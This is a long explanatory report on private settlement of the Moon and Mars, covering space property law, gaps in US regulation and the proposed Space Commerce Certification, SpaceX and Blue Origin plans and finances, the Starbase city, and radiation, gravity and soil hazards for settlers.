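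Suppose an American company files a deed to ten square kilometres near the lunar south pole, and a Chinese company begins drilling there. If American courts do nothing, the deed gives its holder no protection from the company most likely to ignore it. If they order the Chinese company to leave and seize its American assets when it refuses, the United States is excluding another country's company from part of the Moon. That would breach the rule of free access and be hard to distinguish from a territorial claim.

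The result changes if the intruder is also American. The United States has jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they go and could forbid one from drilling on another's site. It did something similar at sea in 1980, when it passed a law that disclaims sovereignty over the seabed but gives miners licences that are exclusive against other Americans. Several states could pass matching laws and respect each other's grants. A company would then have something close to title against anyone from those states, but no claim against anyone else. The objection about enforcement therefore rules out ownership against the whole world, but not this more limited kind. If the group came to include nearly every country able to reach the Moon, its members would in effect have divided the surface among themselves.

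Salter argues instead that property does not always need a state. In work with the economist Peter Leeson, he pointed to medieval merchants, who took disputes to private judges and refused to trade with anyone who ignored a ruling. Neighbouring companies on the Moon might well respect each other's boundaries for the same reason, since each would want help in an emergency. He also imagines whole communities run by contract. But a boycott does not work against a newcomer with its own rockets and supplies, and a small firm that depends on its neighbour's landing pad can hardly boycott that neighbour.

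The Space Settlement Institute, a small American advocacy group, drafted a bill to make lunar land a source of money. It would have required American courts to recognise a claim of up to 600,000 square miles, about 4 percent of the Moon, by the first company to build a permanently inhabited settlement there and offer regular passage to paying customers. At $100 an acre, that much land would sell for about $38 billion. Congress has never adopted the bill.

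The institute argued that the United States would only be recognising ownership that the settlers had acquired by living there, not granting it. Its own business plan undermines this distinction. Buyers on Earth would be paying for lunar acres they might never visit, and there would be little to sell them unless American courts protected their title. The settlers would also occupy only a few of the 600,000 square miles, so living there could hardly justify a claim to the rest.

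The opponents have the better case on full title to land, but in practice a founder may not need it. The company would own its buildings and the ice it extracted, and a safety zone would keep most visitors at a distance. But it would have no deed to sell or mortgage and no legal right to keep out a determined rival. The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) reports that Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer at the University of Mississippi, considers the treaty too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory and wants states to agree on clearer rules. Until they do, the first company to occupy a good site will have a large advantage over the second, even without title.

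### Who supervises an American habitat

American law divides space activity by type, and Congress gave each type to a different agency. The March 2026 plan for closing the gaps, Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), lists who licenses what. The office is the part of the Commerce Department that deals with the space industry. For a company putting a habitat on the Moon, the division looks like this:

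| Part of the project | Agency | What the agency examines |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the habitat | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Danger to the public, and a review of the cargo for security and treaty problems |
| Radio links with Earth | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Frequencies and space debris |
| Photographing the Earth | Office of Space Commerce | Remote sensing |
| Living, building and mining on the Moon | No agency with clear authority | |
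| Bringing people home | FAA | Danger to the public during re-entry |

The FAA's cargo review is the closest thing to an approval for the habitat itself. In 2016 the agency used it to clear a lunar lander planned by Moon Express, after the company volunteered extra information about what it would do on the surface. But the review takes place before launch, and Article VI also requires continuing supervision. The FAA has no general power to inspect a habitat five years after launch or order repairs to its air supply.

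The gap already affects satellites. *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes Earendil-1, a satellite designed to reflect sunlight toward the Earth at night. The FCC had authority over the satellite's radio and licensed it, but said that concerns about the satellite's purpose lay outside the agency's jurisdiction.

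Since 2004, Congress has also denied the FAA general power to make safety rules for crew and passengers on private spacecraft. The agency may act against a particular design or practice only after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The company must tell passengers the risks in writing, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must accept those risks before they fly. Congress meant the limit to last eight years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2024, to 1 January 2028.

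The industry defends this "learning period" by arguing that rules written too early would lock in the wrong designs. That was reasonable when the customers were a few adults taking a short flight at their own risk. Informed consent suits a settlement much less well. A child born there would not have consented, and an adult who accepted the risks of a six-month journey could not have known the state of the habitat's air filters ten years later. The end of the learning period would not solve this problem, because the FAA's powers cover only launch and re-entry. The agency could then regulate the ship that carried the settlers, but not their habitat.

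*Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts how the 2015 act that granted ownership of resources also required the Obama administration to propose a regulator for new kinds of space activity. The administration chose the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA. Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent its own plan in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a different one, and both stalled. No agency held the job during the years the two departments competed for it.

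### Space Commerce Certification

President Donald Trump tried to bypass the deadlock with an executive order on 13 August 2025. He directed the Commerce Department to propose a form of mission authorization, meaning a procedure for approving activities that Article VI covers but that no existing licence clearly covers. The department circulated a draft in December and a fuller version in March 2026, under the name Space Commerce Certification.

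Certification would be voluntary and free, and any American company could apply. The applicant would describe its spacecraft, say where it would operate and when it would start and stop, and declare that the craft was not a weapon and carried no weapons of mass destruction. The Office of Space Commerce would do some basic checks and pass the application to other agencies, including the State Department, the Department of War and NASA.

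Those agencies would have 30 days to respond and could request up to two 30-day extensions. An agency could block a mission or attach a condition only if it identified a specific and compelling risk. It would also have to show that its remedy would work, that the government could not already deal with the risk, and that no less restrictive remedy would work. Commerce would have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if the agencies disagreed. A dispute between cabinet secretaries would go to the president.

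The proposal sets a "presumption of approval". Commerce could refuse only if

- the applicant was unlikely or unable to keep its commitments;
- the mission was likely to harm national security;
- it was likely to put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage its foreign relations; or
- it was likely to create unacceptable danger to space operations, property in space or the public.

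For the last three, Commerce would first have to consider whether conditions could fix the problem. A company that was turned down could ask the secretary to reconsider, or apply again at any time.

Supervision after approval would normally be light. The company might send periodic statements that it was complying, and officials would look more closely if the mission changed or they saw credible signs of trouble. They could revoke the certificate for violations that the company failed to correct. A change in the operation's ownership or control could also be grounds for amending the certificate or starting again, which might matter a good deal if a founder sold an inhabited settlement.

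This procedure suits a robot that refuels satellites better than it suits a settlement. Applicants must say when operations will end, but a settlement may have no planned end. One certificate can cover several spacecraft only if the applicant can foresee what they will do, and nobody can foresee how a town will grow. More seriously, none of the grounds for refusal mentions residents. An official might interpret "public safety" broadly enough to include their air supply, or treat an abusive labour contract as a breach of America's human rights commitments. But the official would have to prove a specific and compelling risk within a few months, and nobody would have to ask how residents could complain or leave.

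The Commerce Department has moved quickly. In July 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that applications would open soon, and in August the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to express interest in a pilot by 5 October. It chose four participants in November, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*, and published a first draft of the application form for public comment. Taylor Jordan, who directs the office, has said it will begin with mature mission types, so a lunar habitat is unlikely to come first.

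The main objection is that Commerce is building a regulatory system without the usual safeguards. An American agency that wants to bind companies normally has to publish a draft rule, take comments from anyone affected, respond to the important ones and defend the result in court if someone sues. The March proposal says that a voluntary scheme "may not require typical rulemaking processes", and presents this as an advantage because the office could change its requirements as it learned. At a House hearing in July, Jordan acknowledged that the office still needed a way to take public comments. Morgan Lewis notes that the office's answer appears to have been the call for expressions of interest, which invited companies to take part. The call had no obvious place for astronomers or people who might one day live in a habitat.

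Commerce can fairly reply that it asked for comments on both drafts and on the form, and that ten years of waiting for Congress had produced no rules. Good general rules are also hard to write for activities that nobody has yet attempted, and officials would probably learn more from four trial cases than from another round of hearings.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because a voluntary certificate could replace binding rules. Commerce suggests that the FCC could waive its debris rules for certified missions and that the FAA could accept the certificate in place of parts of its cargo review. Those rules protect other people, and conditions that Commerce had negotiated with one company at a time would replace them. The agencies would decide whether to do this, and companies would still need their launch and radio licences, which limits the damage.

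Under a voluntary scheme, a company that expected awkward conditions could also choose not to apply. The United States would still have a duty to other countries under Article VI to ensure authorization and supervision of that company, but Commerce would have no power to impose either. Jordan told the House that filling the gaps completely may require authority his office lacks. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, would not yet say whether legislation was needed, and worried that the process might burden companies. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said of the long search for a system, "We have not yet landed on a solution".

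### The proclamation of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, Trump issued a proclamation titled *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). Its introduction promises that the United States will lead the "exploration, development, use, and settlement" of space. Its formal part, a single sentence reproduced in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* (Cowing, 2026), declares that the solar system and everything beyond are "the province of all humans" and are open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens". It requires this presence to be consistent with American law and the country's international obligations.

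Because of that last condition, the proclamation does not change the law. Some presidential proclamations, such as those that impose tariffs, have legal force because Congress has passed a law that lets the president act in that way. This one names no such law. It gives nobody land, a licence or an exemption, and a settler would gain nothing by relying on it in court. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, points out that it provides no direction or funding either. The order of August 2025, by contrast, gave a department a task. Cowing, who edits NASA Watch, asked what the proclamation's words did that treaties had not already done decades ago.

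The proclamation's wording differs slightly from that of the Outer Space Treaty, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". The proclamation applies the phrase to space itself. This was almost certainly not meant to suggest that everyone owns space in common, though a literal reading might. Trump had rejected the idea of a global commons in an order of April 2020, and Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase was consistent with the treaty and did not make space a global commons in the legal sense.

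The proclamation may still influence officials deciding whether a private settlement would harm American foreign relations, since they now know what the president thinks of settlements. He went further than the text in a speech at NASA on 6 November, where he presented the proclamation as opening space to American settlers who would build an "American civilization", according to *特朗普单方面宣布把太空开放给美国移民* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The written version refers to an "interplanetary civilization".

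Phoenix's headline said that Trump had "unilaterally" opened space to American settlers. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported the other half of the sentence, that he had declared space the heritage of humanity, in *Трамп объявил Солнечную систему и весь космос достоянием человечества* (2026). Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government appears to have responded officially.

Russia and China had both stated relevant positions shortly before. In early September, after Trump posted a picture of the Moon with a caption claiming it for the United States, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down, saying he did not think Trump had really "declared" the Moon American, as Lenta.ru's *В Кремле отреагировали на слова Трампа о принадлежности Луны США* (2026) reported. But he also said that Russia opposed ideas of "privatisation" in space, according to *Песков* (2026)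 in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. A Chinese paper on space governance, published on 23 October, opposed any use of space that harms other countries' sovereignty, security or development interests, according to AsiaOne's *China opposes arms race in space, official document shows* (2026). China would probably object on the same grounds if an American company fenced off a lunar ice field, and it is one of the few countries able to send someone to drill there anyway.

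## SpaceX and Blue Origin turn settlement into business plans, 2016 to 2026

SpaceX and Blue Origin are the companies most likely to need a habitat licence, which does not yet exist. Both shifted their focus towards the Moon in early 2026. Blue Origin paused its tourist flights in January to concentrate on lunar landers, and SpaceX put a Moon city ahead of Mars in February. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, which required it to describe its plans in a document that investors could sue over.

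### Musk's dates for Mars

Musk has been giving dates for Mars for a decade, often with the caveat that they were aspirations.

| When he said it | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An uncrewed capsule lands in 2018; people leave Earth in 2024 and arrive in 2025 | SpaceX dropped the capsule in 2017, and nobody left |
| September 2017 | Two cargo ships land in 2022; people follow in 2024 | Starship made its first full test flight in April 2023 |
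| December 2020 | People land in 2026, or in 2024 with luck | Nobody landed |
| September 2024 | Uncrewed Starships leave in 2026; people leave in 2028 | SpaceX put the Moon first in February 2026 |
| July 2026 | The first cargo leaves for the Moon and Mars by the end of the year; people reach Mars within five years | No cargo had left by early December |

In 2016 Musk expected people to reach Mars in 2025, but by 2026 he had moved the date to 2031, a slip of six years in ten. If the date keeps slipping at that rate, the first people will arrive in about 2039. This forecast is crude, but it rests on more evidence than the latest announcement.

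SpaceX tends to finish its rockets eventually. Musk said in 2011 that Falcon Heavy would be ready in 2013, and it flew in 2018. But a rocket is a single product that the company can test until it works. A city also needs farms, hospitals and many willing residents, and SpaceX has no record with any of those.

### The Moon first

Musk's main reason for the change was that the Moon would give engineers more practice. A ship can leave for the Moon about every ten days and arrive in two, while a ship bound for Mars has to wait up to 26 months for the planets to line up and then travel for about six months. In ten years, engineers would get about 365 chances to fly to the Moon and four or five to fly to Mars. This is a strong argument because SpaceX learns by flying hardware, breaking it and flying again. But choosing the Moon weakens the case for settlement as a refuge, since a war or an epidemic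 on Earth could reach it in days.

The dates have changed repeatedly since. In February SpaceX was aiming to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in March 2027, Ganiev (2026) reported on the Russian site Hi-News, citing The Wall Street Journal. In July Musk expected astronauts on the Moon in two or three years and a permanent, self-sufficient city there within ten, according to the Chinese site TMTPost (钛媒体). People could settle in the city or visit on holiday. He also expected thousands of people to reach Mars in 10 to 12 years. The most recent dates are in *Mars 2031 or Bust... Maybe!* (Green, 2026), which gives 2028 for the start of the lunar missions and 2031 for a landing on Mars.

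### Starship and refuelling in orbit

On Starship's second orbital flight, in November 2026, the upper stage spent about 22 hours in space and circled the Earth 14 times before two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, called this the first catch of a Starship returning from orbit. SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight after its engines shut down too early. The company also has yet to show that a ship can fly again soon after a catch, because engineers must first check how re-entry affected the heat shield and engines.

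No Starship can reach the Moon's surface on a single load of fuel. The ship uses nearly all its propellant getting into orbit and has to fill up again there. The rocket equation gives the amount it needs:

propellant = m × (e^(Δv/v) − 1)

Here m is the mass of the ship and its cargo, Δv is the total change in speed the trip requires, and v is the speed of the engines' exhaust. Suppose a ship weighs 120 tonnes empty, carries 100 tonnes of cargo, and expels exhaust at 3.7 kilometres per second. A one-way trip from low orbit to the lunar surface requires a Δv of about 6 kilometres per second, so the ship needs roughly 890 tonnes of propellant. If each tanker delivers 100 tonnes, SpaceX has to fly nine tankers to land one ship.

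The number of tanker launches needed is in dispute. Greenwood reports that Musk expects six or eight, while Charlie Precourt, who sits on NASA's safety advisory panel, has suggested as many as 22. The number depends largely on how much propellant each tanker delivers and how much boils away while the ship waits for the next one, and nobody has measured either in flight.

Spacecraft have passed ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, but Starship burns methane and oxygen, which stay liquid only at around −160 °C or below. In weightlessness the liquid also drifts around the tank, so the ships have to accelerate gently to settle it over the outlet. By August SpaceX had moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one Starship but had never tried to move it between two ships, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026).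 An engineer quoted by NASA (2026) called refuelling of this kind "one of the toughest engineering challenges in spaceflight".

A few astronauts could reach the Moon even if refuelling stayed slow and expensive, but a settlement could not grow that way. A Moon town of 10,000 people that needed ten tonnes of equipment and supplies per resident would require 100,000 tonnes of cargo, or 1,000 Starship landings. On the two estimates above, those landings would need between 8,000 and 22,000 tanker flights. SpaceX flew 170 rockets in 2025, a record for the company. At that pace, the tanker flights alone would take 47 years on Musk's figure and 129 on Precourt's. At three launches a day, they would take 7 or 20 years. SpaceX designed Starship to fly several times a day, and the plan for a city depends on it reaching that rate.

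SpaceX also depends on the FAA. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June, SpaceX reports that several Starship failures led to official mishap investigations. Each time, Starship could not fly again until the agency was satisfied that the fault did not endanger the public. Under current rules, Starship also needs a waiver to return to its launch site.

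### What SpaceX tells investors

SpaceX says in its prospectus that its mission is to make life multiplanetary, to understand the universe and "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars". It also warns that taking people to the Moon and Mars involves "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" and may never make money. Its list of future markets includes passenger flights to the Moon, all transport to Mars, and factories and power stations on both, but it concedes that none of these industries exists today. It tells investors that the timetable for a lunar economy may be impossible to determine, though Musk gave an interviewer a timetable five weeks later.

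Spending is better evidence than either these warnings or the mission statement. Companies warn of a wide range of dangers, including hurricanes in SpaceX's case, because investors who were warned have a harder time suing. The mission statement is biased toward optimism because it helps to sell shares and recruit engineers.

SpaceX spent $20.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. About $12.7 billion of that went to AI, $4.2 billion to Starlink and related services, and $3.8 billion to rockets and spacecraft. AI's share rose from 61 percent in 2025 to 76 percent in the first three months of 2026. The company estimates that it could one day compete for $28.5 trillion of annual business. AI accounts for 93 percent of that estimate and space for a little over 1 percent, with no line for settlements.

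SpaceX told buyers that the money from its share sale would similarly pay for AI computing, launch sites, rockets and satellites. Fortune (2026) found that the company had already promised more than three quarters of it to lenders and to EchoStar, which is selling SpaceX radio spectrum. Better rockets bring a settlement closer, whatever SpaceX builds them for, but almost none of the spending in these accounts is for what settlers would need after landing.

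Marex, the firm that handled the offer to small investors in Britain, called the investment case "speculative in several respects" in a summary reproduced in SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). Marex had also considered the risk that these investors might not appreciate how speculative the long-term plans were.

### xAI, computing in orbit and factories on the Moon

AI takes up so much of the budget because SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and had bought the social network X a year earlier. Musk controlled all three companies. The AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink and related services earned. Before the merger, SpaceX could have spent those earnings on Starship, but now Starship competes with AI for them.

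SpaceX presents the merger as part of the route to settlement. AI needs a lot of electricity, and the company argues that power grids on Earth cannot grow fast enough. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight and can produce over five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground. SpaceX therefore wants to put AI computers in orbit with the panels, starting as early as 2028, and eventually to add 100 gigawatts of computing there every year.

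By SpaceX's own figures, that would mean launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. The company launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, so it would have to launch about 450 times as much. With 100 tonnes on each Starship, it would need 10,000 launches a year, or about one every 53 minutes. The company admits that nobody has run this kind of AI hardware in orbit and that engineers could not easily repair it.

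SpaceX next intends to make things on the Moon and launch them into space with a mass driver, a long track that accelerates cargo with electromagnets, without a rocket. The Moon suits this because it has weak gravity and no air to slow the cargo. In Space.com's *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, Musk says of the factories, "It’s going to happen". SpaceX expects a lunar presence to let it add computing a terawatt at a time, ten times the yearly goal for satellites launched from Earth.

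O'Neill also planned to launch lunar material with a mass driver, but he meant it for habitats and solar power stations. The difference matters for settlement. The best argument for the merger is that if computing in orbit is profitable, SpaceX will have a reason to fly Starship thousands of times a year, and settlers could travel on the same cheap rockets. However, the satellites need no residents, and robots might run the factories with a few dozen technicians on rotation. SpaceX could carry out the whole lunar plan and end up with a large outpost rather than a settlement.

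SpaceX has also found an easier way to make money from AI by renting out computers on the ground. In May, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. A year of those payments would be more than three times the space division's 2025 revenue. If ground computers remain this profitable, SpaceX's other shareholders will have little reason to want computers on the Moon.

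### A billion shares for a million people

SpaceX's board has tied a share award to each of these ambitions. The larger award, for settling Mars, would give Musk a billion shares in 15 equal tranches, each with its own target for the company's total market value. The highest target, $7.5 trillion, is more than four times what SpaceX was worth at the offering price. Musk earns none of the shares until the Mars settlement has a million inhabitants, and he must still be working for the company when the board certifies that it does. Reports from April put the award at 200 million shares because they predate a five-for-one split in May.

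At the offering price of $135, a billion shares would be worth $135 billion, but they seem unlikely to change what Musk does next year. If 100 people landed in 2031 and the population doubled at every launch opportunity, it would pass a million in about 2060, when Musk would be in his late eighties. He also has about 4.8 billion shares with no such condition, so each dollar added to the share price immediately makes him about $4.8 billion richer. If money influences him at all, it gives him a reason to focus on whatever will raise the price soon, which at present is mostly AI and Starlink.

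The award's Mars condition is a weak commitment, because if SpaceX never sends anyone there, Musk faces no penalty beyond not collecting the award. Defenders can say the condition still serves its purpose, because Musk gets nothing extra for merely making the company valuable, and SpaceX is publicly committed to a goal that most boards would quietly drop.

The condition would have more influence if a settlement ever came close to the target. With 950,000 people on Mars, the company's chief executive would stand to gain hundreds of billions of dollars from 50,000 more arrivals, and each departure would move him further from the award. Because the award depends on headcount, he would have a reason to fill the city before it was safe and to make leaving difficult. He can also elect and remove the directors who would certify that the population had reached one million.

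The second award, of about 302 million shares, depends on data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is a thousand times SpaceX's goal for its satellites and over five times the power humanity uses today.

### Ten votes a share

Musk has already received something from both awards, because he can vote the shares before he has earned them.

Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. If a company has 100 shares and its founder owns ten, all Class B, the founder has 100 votes and the Class A shareholders have 90, so a tenth of the shares is enough to win every ballot. More generally, anyone whose Class B shares make up more than one eleventh of all shares in such a company controls it.

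Musk is far above that line. Counting both awards, he holds about 46 percent of SpaceX's shares and 82.3 percent of the vote. The voting figure comes from the prospectus and assumes that the banks running the sale took up their full option on extra shares. SpaceX announced that they had when the sale closed on 15 June. Without the billion Mars shares he would have about 79 percent of the vote, so that award has already given him about three percentage points, although no one has yet set foot on Mars.

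He could also sell about 3.7 billion shares, worth some $500 billion at the offering price, and keep a majority of the votes. Each sale would reduce his votes, because a Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. Class B holders also elect most of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist. Stock exchange rules usually require a majority of independent directors, but a company controlled by one person can claim an exemption, and SpaceX intends to.

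This control protects the Mars plan from impatient shareholders but not from Musk. In February he changed SpaceX's destination from Mars to the Moon, and he could change it again without asking anyone, although the company is worth more than a trillion dollars. Settlers who depended on SpaceX for supplies would have to trust Musk to stay interested, and after him, whoever held his shares.

### Blue Origin's landers

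Blue Origin has promised and published less than SpaceX. It is a private company with no prospectus, so outsiders have to judge it by what it builds. It is developing two versions of its Blue Moon lander, a smaller one for cargo and a larger one for astronauts. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop flying its small New Shepard rocket for at least two years so that staff could work on its lunar program. New Shepard was its only passenger business and had taken dozens of people, including Bezos, to the edge of space for a few minutes.

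The choice and the larger lander's fuel both fit Bezos's view that his generation should build the infrastructure. The lander burns hydrogen and oxygen, which a future plant could make from lunar ice, whereas Starship's methane contains carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. Blue Origin has also made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, so that a base might produce its own power equipment. But hydrogen has to stay at about −253 °C, far colder than methane, and Blue Origin's plan for carrying astronauts also relies on refuelling in space.

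Blue Origin's main problem at present is its rocket, New Glenn. The company's landers need it, and Blue Origin has been working to get it flying again since the explosion in May. New Glenn had launched two small NASA probes bound for Mars the previous November, while Musk's SpaceX has yet to send anything there with Starship.

### Public money

The American government is paying for many of the first steps. NASA chose SpaceX in 2021 to build a lunar lander for $2.9 billion, and in 2023 it hired Blue Origin to build a second for $3.4 billion. Blue Origin said it would put in more than that of its own money. According to Greenwood, NASA has invested nearly $7 billion in the lander programme and expects the total to pass $18 billion by 2030. The military is an even larger customer. In 2025 the Space Force assigned launches worth about $5.9 billion to SpaceX and $2.4 billion to Blue Origin.

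NASA added to the demand in March 2026, when its administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a plan to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base near the Moon's south pole. He also paused work on NASA's planned station in lunar orbit. The base will need landers, rovers and power supplies, and NASA intends to buy much of this from companies. The base would be an outpost, with crews going home after their missions. But a private town nearby could use the same landing methods, and perhaps the same landing pads, which would cost much less than starting from nothing.

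SpaceX could survive without NASA, since Starlink now brings in most of its revenue, but losing government work would still hurt it badly. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. The company warns that officials can cancel such contracts whenever they choose, that Congress funds them a year at a time, and that its standing may depend on which party is in power. Blue Origin has no equivalent of Starlink and relies on government contracts, commercial customers and Bezos.

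Taxpayers have a stake in settlement, though few have been asked about it. The money Congress voted to land astronauts on the Moon also helps SpaceX learn to refuel Starship, which it must do to build its own city. Defenders of the contracts can fairly reply that NASA gets a lander at a fixed price and that SpaceX has to absorb any overrun. The government could also make safety rules for future residents a condition of a contract, which would be quicker than waiting for Congress to create a licence.

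### Starbase, Texas

SpaceX already has a town on Earth, at the southern tip of Texas, where it launches Starship. The company bought most of a small coastal village there and built housing for its workers. In December 2024 it asked the county to let residents vote on forming a city called Starbase, pointing out that it already managed roads and utilities and provided schooling and medical care. On 3 May 2025 residents approved the city by 212 votes to 6. Most of the voters worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did. Bobby Peden, a SpaceX vice-president, became mayor unopposed, and the two other members of the city commission also had ties to the company.

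The city can levy property taxes, issue building permits and regulate land use. Within weeks it warned some owners that a new zoning plan might end their right to keep using their property as they had been. Texas law requires that wording, so the notice was less threatening than it sounded. Still, the owners faced a city government run by people from the company that wanted to expand around them.

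SpaceX got these powers through an ordinary Texas procedure, without having to create a country as the seasteaders tried to do. The new city remains under county, state and federal law. An engineer who falls out with the company may lose her job and her home in the same week, but she can sue in a Texas court, complain to a federal inspector and drive to Brownsville in under an hour.

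## Whether people could live in a settlement off Earth

Settlers on Mars would have to make their own breathable air, bury their homes for protection from cosmic rays, and live in low gravity, none of which Starbase's residents have to do. Adults have lived in orbit for more than a year at a time, but they relied on regular deliveries from Earth. Nobody has kept a sealed habitat running for decades, and it is not known whether people could raise healthy children off Earth.

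### Radiation on Mars

Researchers have measured radiation better than any other hazard on Mars. The planet has no global magnetic field, and its atmosphere is less than 1 percent as thick as Earth's, so cosmic rays reach the ground. NASA's Curiosity rover has carried a radiation detector there since August 2012. *Mars’ Surface Radiation Environment Measured with the Mars Science Laboratory’s Curiosity Rover* (Hassler, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2013) reported an average dose of 0.64 millisieverts a day. The millisievert is a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to living tissue.

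American nuclear workers are allowed up to 50 millisieverts of radiation a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Deep Space*. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2022) sets an astronaut's career limit at 600 millisieverts, which corresponds to roughly a 3 percent risk of dying from the exposure. SwRI, a Texas institute that leads the team behind a radiation detector, gives a rate of 1.8 millisieverts a day inside the spacecraft, so the flight to Mars alone would use up about half the career limit.

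| Exposure | Dose in millisieverts |
|---|---|
| American limit for nuclear workers | 50 a year |
| NASA limit for astronauts | 600 in a career |
| 180-day flight to Mars | about 325 |
| Unshielded year on Mars, active Sun | about 230 |
| Unshielded year on Mars, quiet Sun | roughly 330 to 390 |
| Round trip with 500 days on Mars | about 1,010 |

A settler without shielding would pass NASA's career radiation limit about 430 days after landing. Hassler and colleagues took their readings when the Sun was near its most active, and an active Sun deflects more cosmic rays. *Crewed Missions to Mars* (2022) reports that the rover's raw dose rate had risen by more than half by 2020. The quiet-Sun row applies the 2013 estimate of biological harm to those later readings.

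Ordinary spacecraft shielding reduces the dose from cosmic rays by only about 7 percent, because the particles break up inside it and produce more radiation. Soil works better because settlers could pile it metres deep. Hassler and colleagues estimated that adding soil reduces the dose until the layer is about three metres thick. Deeper than that, the rock's own radioactivity matters more than cosmic rays. Radiation from solar storms is easier to block. In one NASA analysis of a capsule, stacking water and supplies around the crew cut their dose in a storm from 210–259 millisieverts to under 70.

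Radiation therefore does not rule out a settlement, but it would keep people indoors most of the time. An adult who spent three hours a day outside and the rest under thick soil would receive about 29 millisieverts a year, which is within the workers' limit. But American rules let nuclear operators expose members of the public, including children, to only 1 millisievert a year on top of natural background, and a child on Mars would reach that after about 37 hours outside. The cancer risk at a given dose is also uncertain, because NASA estimates it from radiation on Earth and, as *Space physiology* (2026) notes, cosmic radiation is difficult to reproduce in experiments.

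### Gravity, pregnancy and childhood

Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, and on the Moon it is 17%. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, during Apollo 17 in 1972. Everything else doctors know about long stays in space comes from stays in weightlessness.

The best new evidence comes from a mouse study, *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function* (Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four male mice spent about four weeks on the International Space Station, some of them in centrifuges that simulated different levels of gravity. At a third of Earth's gravity, slightly less than on Mars, the fibres in a sensitive leg muscle kept most of their size, but the animals' grip weakened and some fibres changed to a type less suited to endurance. At two thirds, the mice kept both their strength and their fibre types.

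Gravity on both the Moon and Mars is well below two thirds of Earth's. But each group had only five or six usable mice, and the mice at one third spent 29 hours weightless after their centrifuge stopped, about three times as long as the mice at two thirds. That could explain part of the difference. Astronauts also exercise for hours a day, so adults on Mars might stay strong enough with training.

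The evidence on reproduction is much thinner. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* (Lung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found reports of slower sperm, damaged DNA and eggs that failed to mature. In one experiment, mice exposed early in pregnancy produced no viable young. But in other results, simulated weightlessness sped up the development of some sperm-forming cells. Medical advice is against pregnancy in space. *Microgravity impairs endocrine signaling and reproductive health of women*, a 2025 review, found a "severe paucity of data" after fifty years of research. According to *Technologized Reproduction in Space* (2026), it is unknown whether sexual intercourse is even possible in space.

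Almost all of these studies concern weightlessness, so Martian gravity could be much safer or nearly as bad. Nobody appears to have raised a mammal from conception to adulthood at 0.38 of Earth's gravity. Researchers could try it with mice in an orbiting centrifuge for a tiny fraction of the cost of a city on Mars. Otherwise, the first children born there would be the test subjects. Bones and muscles grow in response to the loads they carry, so someone who grew up on Mars might be too weak to live on Earth, and a guaranteed ticket to Earth would be of little use to them.

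The spinning habitats that Bezos prefers could avoid this problem by providing full Earth gravity. They would still need thick walls against radiation.

In April 2026, Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back in about ten days. They carried chips containing living cells from their own bone marrow, which researchers are comparing with identical chips kept on Earth. NASA finished its first round of medical tests on the crew 45 days after splashdown and was still analysing the data in June. Wyss Institute's *The Science Behind NASA’s Artemis II Mission* (2026), published on 30 November, describes the chip experiment but gives no findings. Fierce Sensors' *With Artemis safely home, NASA eyes radiation for future flights* put the wait for peer-reviewed results at six to 18 months. The results should help NASA plan short missions, but the crew never landed, so the flight cannot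 show how bodies cope with years of lunar gravity.

### Soil and sealed air

Martian soil is poisonous because it contains perchlorate, a salt that stops the thyroid gland from absorbing the iodine it needs to make thyroid hormone. A shortage of this hormone is most dangerous for fetuses and infants, whose brains need it to develop. NASA's Phoenix lander measured about half a percent perchlorate in the soil in 2008. By the American government's safety standard, a 70-kilogram adult should swallow no more than about 49 micrograms a day, the amount in a hundredth of a gram of such soil. Dust on a spacesuit could easily carry that much indoors. Perchlorate would also make farming more work, though still possible, since settlers could rinse it out of soil with water before planting, and some bacteria break it down into chloride and oxygen.

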